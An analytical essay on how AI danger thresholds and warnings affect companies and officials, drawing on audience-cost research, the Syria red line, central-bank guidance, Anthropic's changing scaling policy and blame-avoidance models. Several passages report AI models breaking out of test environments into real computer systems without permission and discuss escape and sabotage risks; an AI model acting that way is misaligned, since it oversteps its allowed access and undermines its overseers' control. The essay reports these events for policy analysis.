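Americans were uneasy about AI well before Coxon's post. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and 10% were more excited. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn, and 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed.

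Gallup didn't specify how much slower AI development would be, and people can favor safety rules without caring enough to change their vote. The timing is more informative. If large majorities wanted regulation in 2025 and Congress began to act only in September 2026, something besides public support must have been missing.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern. This suggests that extreme warnings need not crowd out concern about other problems. However, Hoes and Gilardi varied only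 the subject of the warnings, not their format, and did not measure whether people acted on their worry.

None of these studies compares one threshold with many indicators, and nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI that does. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could tell one group that AI had crossed a line announced two years earlier, show a second group five indicators based on the same facts, give a third group a sentence from a worried insider, and ask everyone to send a message to their representative. If about half the people in one group would send it, detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups takes roughly 1,600 people in each. Three groups would need about 4,800 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

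### Why September

The strongest reaction in these two years followed a plain sentence, not a threshold or a dashboard. The sentence wasn't new, so the reaction doesn't show that plain sentences work best. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 60 senators attended private forums on AI that year and produced a framework but no law. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that one recent Congress considered over 150 AI bills and enacted none.

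Who gave the warning may explain part of the difference. Coxon had given up money to speak, which made it harder to accuse him of marketing. The News International gives more weight to Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Most earlier insiders had spoken after leaving, and a company can dismiss a warning from a former employee more easily than one from the head of one of its safety teams.

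The months before the post probably mattered more. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies listed "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" ahead of the whistleblowers. The proposals also respond to those incidents. The White House accord calls for companies to keep their models from hacking systems in unintended ways, and Khanna's bill includes measures to keep models from escaping onto the internet. On this account, Coxon's sentence worked because it gave people an explanation for things they had already seen in the news. A break-out is also a bit like a bright line that nobody had announced, since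 it either happens or doesn't and can be dated to a particular day.

Some of the apparent response to Coxon's post had started before it. The News International credits Coxon with bringing Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar together, but Gold reported two days after the post that a bipartisan bill might be about a week away, and senators don't usually negotiate a bill in two days. Lieu's kill switch proposal also predates the post. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognized problem, a ready-made proposal and a favorable political moment coincide. Coxon drew attention to the problem and proposals already existed, but the political moment was unfavorable because Congress was about to leave Washington.

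House members who demanded urgent action in mid-September knew that almost nothing could reach a vote before the November election, so they had nothing to lose and might win over some voters. The election may also have stopped a bill that would have passed in a quieter month. Both effects widen the gap between what members said and what they did, so September is a poor guide to how much a warning can achieve.

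Comparing June with September doesn't isolate the effect of format either, because the warnings differed in other ways. Anthropic's June warning included numbers and came from a company about to sell shares. Coxon's September warning had no numbers, and it came after a summer of break-outs, from a man who had just given up his shares. A declared line was never tested. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test of whether the alarm had any force, because its members will have nearly two years before they can cite an election as a reason for not acting.

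## Whether a declared line binds those who declare it

Supporters of a bright line think it has commitment value, meaning that whoever draws the line faces greater consequences for doing nothing once AI crosses it. Congress had drawn no such line when its members went home in September 2026. If it had announced in 2024 that a certain level of AI research automation would require a new law, those members would have had to explain why they had not kept their promise.

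Other people have to impose the penalty for ignoring a declared line, and they don't always do so. Suppose a man tells his office that he will quit smoking on January 1. The announcement may help him quit if his colleagues can see him smoke on January 2, know that the promise was his, and enjoy teasing him. It would help much less if he smoked only at home, if he had said that "we should all smoke less", or if nobody at work cared. Similarly, for a line for AI research to bind, people have to see that AI has crossed it, know who was supposed to respond, and care enough about the broken promise to punish it.

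### What backing down costs a leader

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon used this idea to explain how governments behave in a crisis. Two governments both say they are ready to fight, but neither believes the other because each could say so privately and back down without consequence. Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support at home, a loss known as an audience cost. A leader who is bluffing has more reason to avoid that risk, so a public threat is better evidence of intent than a private message. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, since voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them.

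Audience costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect a heavy penalty don't back down, or never make the threat. In 2007 Michael Tomz avoided this problem with a survey experiment on 1,127 American adults, who read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another the president threatened to push the invaders back, but did nothing when they continued. About a third of people disapproved of the president who had stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who had made the empty threat, a gap of 16 percentage points. Neither president sent troops to fight, so the gap came from the broken threat. The gap was larger when the president had moved forces before backing down.

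Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later found that some of this disapproval was for threatening force in the first place. A leader who draws a line for AI could likewise lose the support of people who never wanted one, whether or not the leader keeps to it.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided clear threats because they wanted to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said earlier. Their findings and Tomz's can both be right, because Tomz's hypothetical president made an unmistakable threat, which real presidents take care not to do. If so, a clear line could bind a politician quite well, which is a reason to expect that few politicians with any power over the outcome will draw one.

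In another set of survey experiments, which Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported in 2012, a president who backed down lost much less approval if he explained that new information had changed the case for acting. The president's party made little difference.

Publishing a dashboard alongside a declared line makes it somewhat easier for a government to back down, because each update gives it new information to cite. Suppose a government has promised to act once AI does half of a company's research. When that happens, the minister can point out that reviewers now catch more planted sabotage than they did when the government made the promise. The minister may be right to wait, but voters can't easily distinguish a good reason from a convenient one, and the experiments suggest that many will accept either. If the government had declared only the line, a minister who wanted to back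 down would have to find an excuse elsewhere.

The experiments probably exaggerate how well the excuse works, because nobody in them disputed the president's new information. An AI company or minister who cited a reassuring indicator could expect an outside evaluator or a former employee to dispute it.

### The red line in Syria

On August 20, 2012, Barack Obama told reporters that his red line in Syria's civil war was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his calculus. He didn't say how many weapons would count, which left the line vague. He also didn't say what he would do if it was crossed, so it was a bright line rather than a trigger. In June 2013 his administration concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale, and it promised the rebels more support.

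The American government estimated that a sarin attack near Damascus on August 21, 2013 killed more than 1,400 people. Obama had set his red line at the movement or use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, and this attack was clearly large enough to cross it. He prepared to bomb Syria, then asked Congress for permission. Before either chamber had voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to hand over its chemical weapons. By June 2014, about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals had left the country.

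Many people think Obama's red line on chemical weapons in Syria failed. He had threatened force and not used it, and Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. Its forces dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 and used sarin again in April 2017. Several of Obama's former defense secretaries said the retreat had damaged American credibility.

Others think Obama's red line worked, because the threat of a strike removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, which the strike itself probably wouldn't have done. Obama said in 2016 that he was proud of the decision. The public seems to have agreed with him at the time. In early September 2013, the Pew Research Center found that 48% of Americans opposed air strikes and 29% supported them. After he put the strikes off, 67% approved of the delay. As Snyder and Borghard would have predicted, most voters cared about whether the United States went to war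 and not much about whether Obama was consistent.

I think what happened before the retreat is more useful evidence. By the summer of 2013 the war had killed around 100,000 people, nearly all with conventional weapons, and Obama had kept American forces out of it. The chemical attack in August brought him within days of a strike, and his earlier statement very likely contributed to that. The line forced him to make a public decision but didn't determine what he would decide. He also tried to attribute the line to others, telling reporters that September, "I didn't set a red line."

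### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied thresholds that nobody declares, such as a tipping point in the climate. In an experiment published in 2012, students played in groups of ten. Each player had 20 chips and could give any number of them to a common pot. If the group gave fewer than 150, every player lost €15. Giving a chip cost up to €1, and each chip in the pot paid every player five cents. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount beforehand, but they did not have to keep their pledges.

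Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Threshold | Loss for missing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | About eight groups in ten avoided the loss |
| 150 chips | Somewhere from €10 to €20 | Most groups still avoided it |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 chips | €15 | Cooperation collapsed, and almost no group had a real chance |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 chips | Somewhere from €10 to €20 | Much the same collapse |

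The payoffs explain the collapse. When a group has given 149 chips and needs 150, the next chip saves its owner €15 and costs at most €1. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the giver, and the five-cent payment brings the chip's value to 20 cents. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best if everyone gave everything, but each player does better by holding back.

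In a second study, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Groups often cooperated when they knew the threshold to within a few chips, and almost always failed when they didn't. With the payoffs above, an extra €1 chip is worth giving only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide.

AI companies face a danger threshold that could lie anywhere in a wide range, because nobody knows how much automation people can safely oversee. Declaring a line doesn't resolve that uncertainty, but a government could create a known threshold by attaching a penalty to the line, such as the loss of a license. A company just short of the line would then know the penalty for crossing it, even if the danger remained uncertain. This works only if an inspector can measure the company's position precisely enough to tell whether it has crossed.

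### Two central banks reach their lines

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England cut interest rates almost to zero. They wanted people to expect rates to stay low and therefore to borrow and spend. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve promised to keep its rate near zero at least while unemployment was above 6.5%, unless it forecast inflation above 2.5% or people began to expect higher inflation in the long run. The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013, with a line at 7% unemployment and exceptions for inflation and financial stability.

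These promises constrained the banks only until they reached the line. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve, insisted that 6.5% was not a trigger. Reaching it would allow officials to consider raising rates but would not require them to.

Unemployment then fell much faster than expected. British unemployment was 7.8% when the Bank of England drew its line, and the Bank did not expect it to reach 7% until 2016. By January 2014 the official figure was 7.1%. In February the Bank's governor, Mark Carney, replaced the line with a broader judgment of how much spare capacity the economy had, and published forecasts for 18 indicators. The Federal Reserve dropped its line in March, when US unemployment was 6.7%, and said it would consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial markets.

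There is a good case for both changes. American unemployment was falling partly because people had given up looking for work, and the official rate doesn't count them. British employers were hiring, but wages and productivity had hardly grown. In both countries the unemployment rate had stopped measuring what the bank cared about, and raising interest rates would probably have done harm. Both banks also kept their word. The Federal Reserve first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%, and the Bank of England waited until November 2017.

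The changes still drew criticism. Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, voted against the new wording because he thought it would create uncertainty and weaken confidence in the inflation target. In June 2014, after Carney had hinted at an earlier rise, the British legislator Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend. Because the Bank had 18 indicators and no rule for combining them, outsiders could not tell when it ought to raise rates or whether it had broken a promise.

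People who hear that a line can move when the evidence changes will expect it to move again, even if the first change was right. The central banks could at least say they had nothing to gain from moving theirs, but an AI company can't, and neither could the governments that loosened Europe's deficit rules after breaking them.

### How two companies wrote their thresholds

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next danger level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) described this trigger as a "forcing function" meant to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. The company also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade rivals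 and governments to act.

By October 2024 the policy had a threshold for AI research, which a model would meet by either fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speeding up AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic separated these very different achievements into two levels with different safeguards. For the lower level, replacing the junior researcher, the company would have to set out the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

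OpenAI's "Critical" level, from its policy of April 2025, is a higher line. Either the fivefold speedup for "several months" or a model that amounts to a superhuman research scientist would cross it, and OpenAI would then halt further development until it had worked out safeguards good enough for that level. If "several months" means six, the company would make two and a half years of progress at the old speed before it had to stop. A month earlier, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposed a much stricter rule, that companies pause when software progress doubles in speed unless they already have strong protections. They would then stop before reaching a threefold acceleration, which the paper treats as the dangerous level.

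OpenAI's policy also allows it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar ones. It must say so publicly, judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. A company might want this clause because losing the lead to a more careless competitor may not make anyone safer. But the clause makes the promise depend on what other companies do, so a reader of the policy can't tell in advance whether OpenAI would stop.

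### Sixteen people and a survey

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The model had done so well on Anthropic's automated tests that most of them no longer helped, so the company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

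The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven participants thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

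METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on this survey. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. Employees could see from the survey's title that it was about the danger level, and one table had questions about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up with only five people, all of whom had given alarming answers, and one of them never directly said that the model fell short.

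METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured anyone to change an answer. Its larger objection was to the question, because progress could speed up enormously without AI fully replacing anyone. For example, AI could run all the experiments and write all the code while people still chose the direction of research. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

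Evidence from outside reviews arrives late. METR started its official review on March 6 and published it on May 8, and the findings didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the review. A company that writes the line, judges whether its own model has crossed it and can block the outside review has a lot of control over what the public and governments see.

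### The policy changes

On February 24, two weeks after its decision about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic can still pause, but it no longer promises to do so on its own if a model reaches a threshold without adequate protections. A new safety roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared," and the company will grade itself on them.

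Anthropic's main defense is that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. By the time a long laboratory study had finished, the company had stronger models. It could hardly persuade a government to act when its own staff weren't sure. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections at higher levels.

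This is a serious argument, and much of it resembles the central banks' reasons for dropping their unemployment figures. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had changed the policy when no model was close to a threshold.

The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Its author accepts that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic benefited from that impression. A commitment's value depends on what its audience believes, and people who first read the exceptions after a company retreats learn to check for them before trusting another commitment.

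The old policy did bind Anthropic to some extent. According to Anthropic, it led the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and in May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards because a model might need them. But that same month, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders.

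### What counts as twice as fast

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified the higher threshold. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic said it meant doubling the pace at which AI's overall capabilities improve.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how far apart these are. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Let m be the usual growth rate from methods and c the rate from computing power. To double the total while c stays the same, methods have to contribute 2(m + c) − c, or 2m + c. Relative to the old rate m, that is

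2 + c/m.

If c is between half of m and equal to m, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so going three times as fast takes nine times the work. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speedup and gets a range of four to nine times the work. She thinks the true figure by November was around ten, since the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

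The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in a March poll might already have put the company over the line under the reading it rejected. I don't think Anthropic's choice of reading was a trick, because it fits the original words better and the researchers may have overestimated their output. But whether the company had passed its most serious research threshold depended on a phrase that careful readers understood in two ways.

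### Anthropic crosses its line

The July version of the policy defines the doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup and the trend seems likely to continue and bring still greater acceleration. The company can declare the threshold met if it observes the doubling or merely expects one.

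Anthropic's public position then changed within a few months:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators suggest an acceleration of less than two |
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
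| November 10 | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But a reporter would need a paragraph to explain the difference, and a bright line is supposed to be clear without that much explanation.

The August report, covered in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), raised Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the August report that progress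 had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the line by then.

The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, a difference that would otherwise matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate of about two ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Barrett and Dannenberg's players failed when the threshold could be up to a third above or below its middle value. Here everybody knows the line is at two, but the company's position is more uncertain than that threshold was. METR may have had better evidence than Anthropic's redactions allowed it to publish.

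Experts read the same report differently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised only that others were surprised, because an estimate published six weeks earlier had already put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

Crossing the line did not require Anthropic to stop. Zinner writes that the company plans to record its critical development work, have AI search those records for suspicious behavior by people or by AI, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test whether its models are aligned. Some of these measures could be valuable, but the company had already said it would pursue all of them whatever its rivals did, and it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.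 Forethought's proposal would have required a pause unless much stronger protections were in place. That proposal counts only software progress. Cotra calculates that a doubling of overall progress implies software progress of 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, which is close to Forethought's danger level, though the comparison is rough because the two use different baseline years.

Anthropic announced the crossing in an amendment to its prospectus for selling shares. Two days later, Zinner checked the company's newsroom and policy page for a separate announcement and found none. American law lets investors sue a company that misleads them, which may have done more than the safety policy to prompt the disclosure. But investors have little reason to punish the crossing itself, since a company that improves its products twice as fast as before may be a better investment.

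The people who did object had less power. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on the threshold and criticism from the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, who condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. They had opposed that race before Anthropic crossed the threshold, so their criticism was not an audience cost, which requires a company to lose people who had been on its side.

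In its September post on measuring the pace of development, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. In a roadmap dated October 19, it said that rules about the pace of research might be needed alongside rules about releasing dangerous models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) gives the deadline for the pace framework, which falls a little over nine weeks after the company declared its threshold met. If development moves at double speed, that period would allow more than four months of progress at the old pace.

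## How officials avoid blame under each kind of warning

No legislator or minister took blame when Anthropic crossed its threshold in November, because the threshold didn't require them to do anything. If a government had adopted it, some official would have had to choose between acting, which looks foolish if nothing happens, and waiting, which looks negligent if something does. An official who wants to stay in office will weigh the blame for each choice as well as the harm to the public, and the design of the warning affects how much blame each choice brings.

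### Why politicians fear blame more than they want credit

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians try harder to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to win credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A government that takes $500 from a thousand families and gives it to a thousand others can expect to lose more votes than it wins.

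The theory also explains why politicians sometimes choose to give up power. By the late 1980s, more than a third of the American federal budget went to programs with automatic adjustments for inflation. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver asks why Congress agreed to this when members could otherwise have voted for higher pensions every election year and taken the credit. One likely reason is that those votes would also have exposed them to complaints that the increases were too small or too expensive.

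Politicians who want to avoid blame may also keep a question off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else, or join a popular cause late. Some members of Congress who demanded urgent action on AI within days of Coxon's post may have joined to avoid blame, though others had probably just changed their minds.

### Presentation, agency and policy

The political scientist Christopher Hood sorts blame avoidance into presentational, agency and policy strategies (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007, *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*).

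Presentation means changing how people see what happened, through excuses, justifications or spin. Suppose a government has said it will treat AI doing half of a leading company's research as dangerous, and one such company reports 52%. A minister who wants to wait can dispute what counts as research. If the government had instead published a dashboard of many indicators, the minister could talk about the ones that improved, without disputing anything.

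An agency strategy avoids blame by giving responsibility to someone else. For example, a minister could ask a testing institute to decide when AI has become dangerous. If the institute only has to check whether AI has crossed a line, the minister still has to answer for the response. If it has to interpret 14 indicators, the institute will take much more of the blame for a mistake. It may get little credit for good results. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, elected officials who were given performance data became more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor.

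Another agency strategy is to pass the question to a new committee, as several members of Congress proposed in September. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) finds that such commissions fail far more often than they succeed. They do best when the parties roughly agree on what to do but want a "collective fig leaf" to protect them from angry voters. The best-known success is the commission behind the 1983 rescue of Social Security, the American public pension. It nearly failed too, even with the advantage of a deadline, because the program was months away from being unable to pay full benefits. A committee on AI would have no such deadline unless Congress set one, for example by requiring it to report within 60 days of AI crossing a specified line.

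Officials can avoid blame through a policy strategy, which is a rule that leaves them little to decide. If a law suspends a company's license to train models once AI does half of the company's research, the minister can say that the law required the suspension. A trigger therefore gives an official who acts much more protection than a bright line with no set response.

Agency and policy strategies work only if officials set them up before the trouble starts. Once newspapers are looking for someone to blame, officials have little left except presentation. Hood and colleagues studied about 100 days of press coverage of two British exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, nearly 17,000 school-leavers got missing or incomplete results, and in England in 2002, examiners had moved the grade boundaries. The researchers expected officials to deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and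 finally admit both. The officials roughly followed that pattern, and ministers took two to three weeks to reach the last stage.

None of this protected officials as well as the theory suggests. Hood and colleagues found reason to doubt that spin works, that delegating a service shields the minister, and that inquiries bury awkward questions. In England the chair of the exam regulator lost his job in September 2002, but the education secretary, Estelle Morris, still resigned four weeks later. Her opponents could also point to a clear line she had set for herself. In 1999 she had told Parliament that she would resign if 11-year-olds missed national targets for reading and mathematics, and in 2002 they missed them. In survey experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), leaders who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who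 deflected it. Officials may therefore avoid blame more than is good for them, but a warning still has to work on officials who behave this way.

### A model of an official's choice

A little arithmetic shows how the design of a warning can change a decision while the danger stays the same. Suppose an official wants only to minimize blame. The official acts if

p × M × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × F × (1 − s).

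Here p is the chance that the danger is real, M is the blame for missing a real danger, and F is the blame for a false alarm. The official can excuse a share d of M, and a rule removes a share s of F by giving the official a justification for acting. The left side is the expected blame for waiting, and the right side is the expected blame for acting.

Suppose p = 0.2, M = 100 and F = 20. These numbers are invented, but M is larger than F because it seems reasonable that officials would be blamed more for missing a catastrophe than for a needless slowdown.

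| Situation | d | s | Blame from waiting | Blame from acting | Decision | Acts only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse and no cover | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | Act | 17% |
| Some indicators look reassuring | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 16 | Wait | 29% |
| AI has crossed an announced line | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | Act | 9% |
| AI has not crossed an announced line | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 16 | Wait | 67% |

The last column comes from setting the two sides equal and solving for p, which gives

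p = F(1 − s) / [F(1 − s) + M(1 − d)].

An official who could point to a crossed line would act on a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but would wait for a two-in-three chance if the line had not been crossed. Having a dashboard of indicators rather than no warning system changes that threshold much less.

The table holds p at 20% throughout, which makes the line look a little worse than it should. If the line tracks the danger well, the danger is lower before AI crosses it, and waiting may be right. Waiting is a problem when other evidence suggests a high risk but the measure behind the line has hardly moved, as happened with OpenAI's perplexity scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

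The model also assumes that people can recognize a false alarm. If a government slows AI research and no disaster follows, voters can't tell whether the slowdown prevented a disaster or there was never any danger. If they treat every quiet outcome as a false alarm, the official risks F in both cases, so the factor (1 − p) drops out of the right side, which becomes 20 in the first row. That equals the blame from waiting, so the official no longer has any reason to act. If the official can point to a crossed line, the blame from acting falls back to 10.

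An official with an even chance of leaving office in an election before the disaster may count only half of M, which has the same effect as an excuse of d = 0.5.

### What voters reward

Nobody has measured M and F for AI, but economists and political scientists have studied how voters treat governments that prepare for other disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. It controlled for each county's fixed characteristics, national trends in each election, and the county's vote in the previous election.

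When federal disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, won no detectable votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that the average dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent roughly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

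Federal disaster officials gave part of the explanation in interviews. After the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had focused on how badly the government helped the victims, and officials who hear complaints only about disaster response will work on improving it.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but they found little sign that voters simply forget. Relief spending from earlier in a president's term won about as many votes as relief in the election year, and even large preparedness projects won none. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was spent collectively, such as on clearing debris. So voters may reward relief more than preparedness partly because some relief is paid to them directly, rather than because it comes after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra couldn't properly separate these explanations because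 only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

Slowing AI research to make it safer is also a public good rather than a payment to individuals, so the discouraging result probably applies to it. But the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, offers some evidence that legislators underestimate how much the public wants preparedness. Both findings could be true if voters want a levee, for example, but don't notice which politician funded it. A public line would help because officials who acted when AI crossed it could at least tell voters when and why they acted.

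Voters do sometimes support prevention. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government spent heavily on airport security, which passengers see every time they fly. In early 2005, experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control, including 67% of voters in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the protection. The disaster in another state persuaded Californians after the warning about their own had failed to. The AI break-outs in the summer of 2026 may have had a similar but much smaller effect on Congress.

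### What a false alarm costs

A government that acts because a line was crossed and turns out to be wrong may lose trust as well as votes. The best evidence on lost trust comes from weather warnings. In a study published in 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Around three-quarters of tornado warnings at the time were false. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill between 12% and 29% more people. This suggests that people learn to ignore warnings, though areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways.

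The evidence from hurricanes is more hopeful. In July 1996 many people on the Carolina coast left home for Hurricane Bertha and later learned that they could have stayed. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after Hurricane Fran hit that September and found that the earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated. Perhaps people see a hurricane that hits a town 100 miles away as a near miss, but see a tornado warning with no tornado as a mistake. If so, an AI warning followed by some visible trouble will damage trust less than one followed by nothing.

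Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested another remedy in the laboratory. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. They followed advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but modestly reducing the false alarms made little difference. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more. A government could similarly announce, along with its line, that it expects serious trouble in perhaps one case out of five, so that four quiet outcomes would be consistent with what it had said.

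These studies measure whether people obey later warnings, while F in the model is what happens to the official who gave the earlier one. The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a closer example. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, some people developed a paralyzing illness after vaccination, and the next administration replaced David Sencer, the head of the federal disease agency, who had recommended the campaign. People blamed him partly for the harm the vaccine did, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of a false alarm. But officials probably remember the loss of his job more clearly than the odds he faced.

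### Deficit targets that nobody had to own

If acting and waiting are both risky, officials can try to make the action automatic. Weaver describes politicians who want a painful change but also want "clean hands", so they pass a law under which the change happens automatically, years later, when some number reaches a set level.

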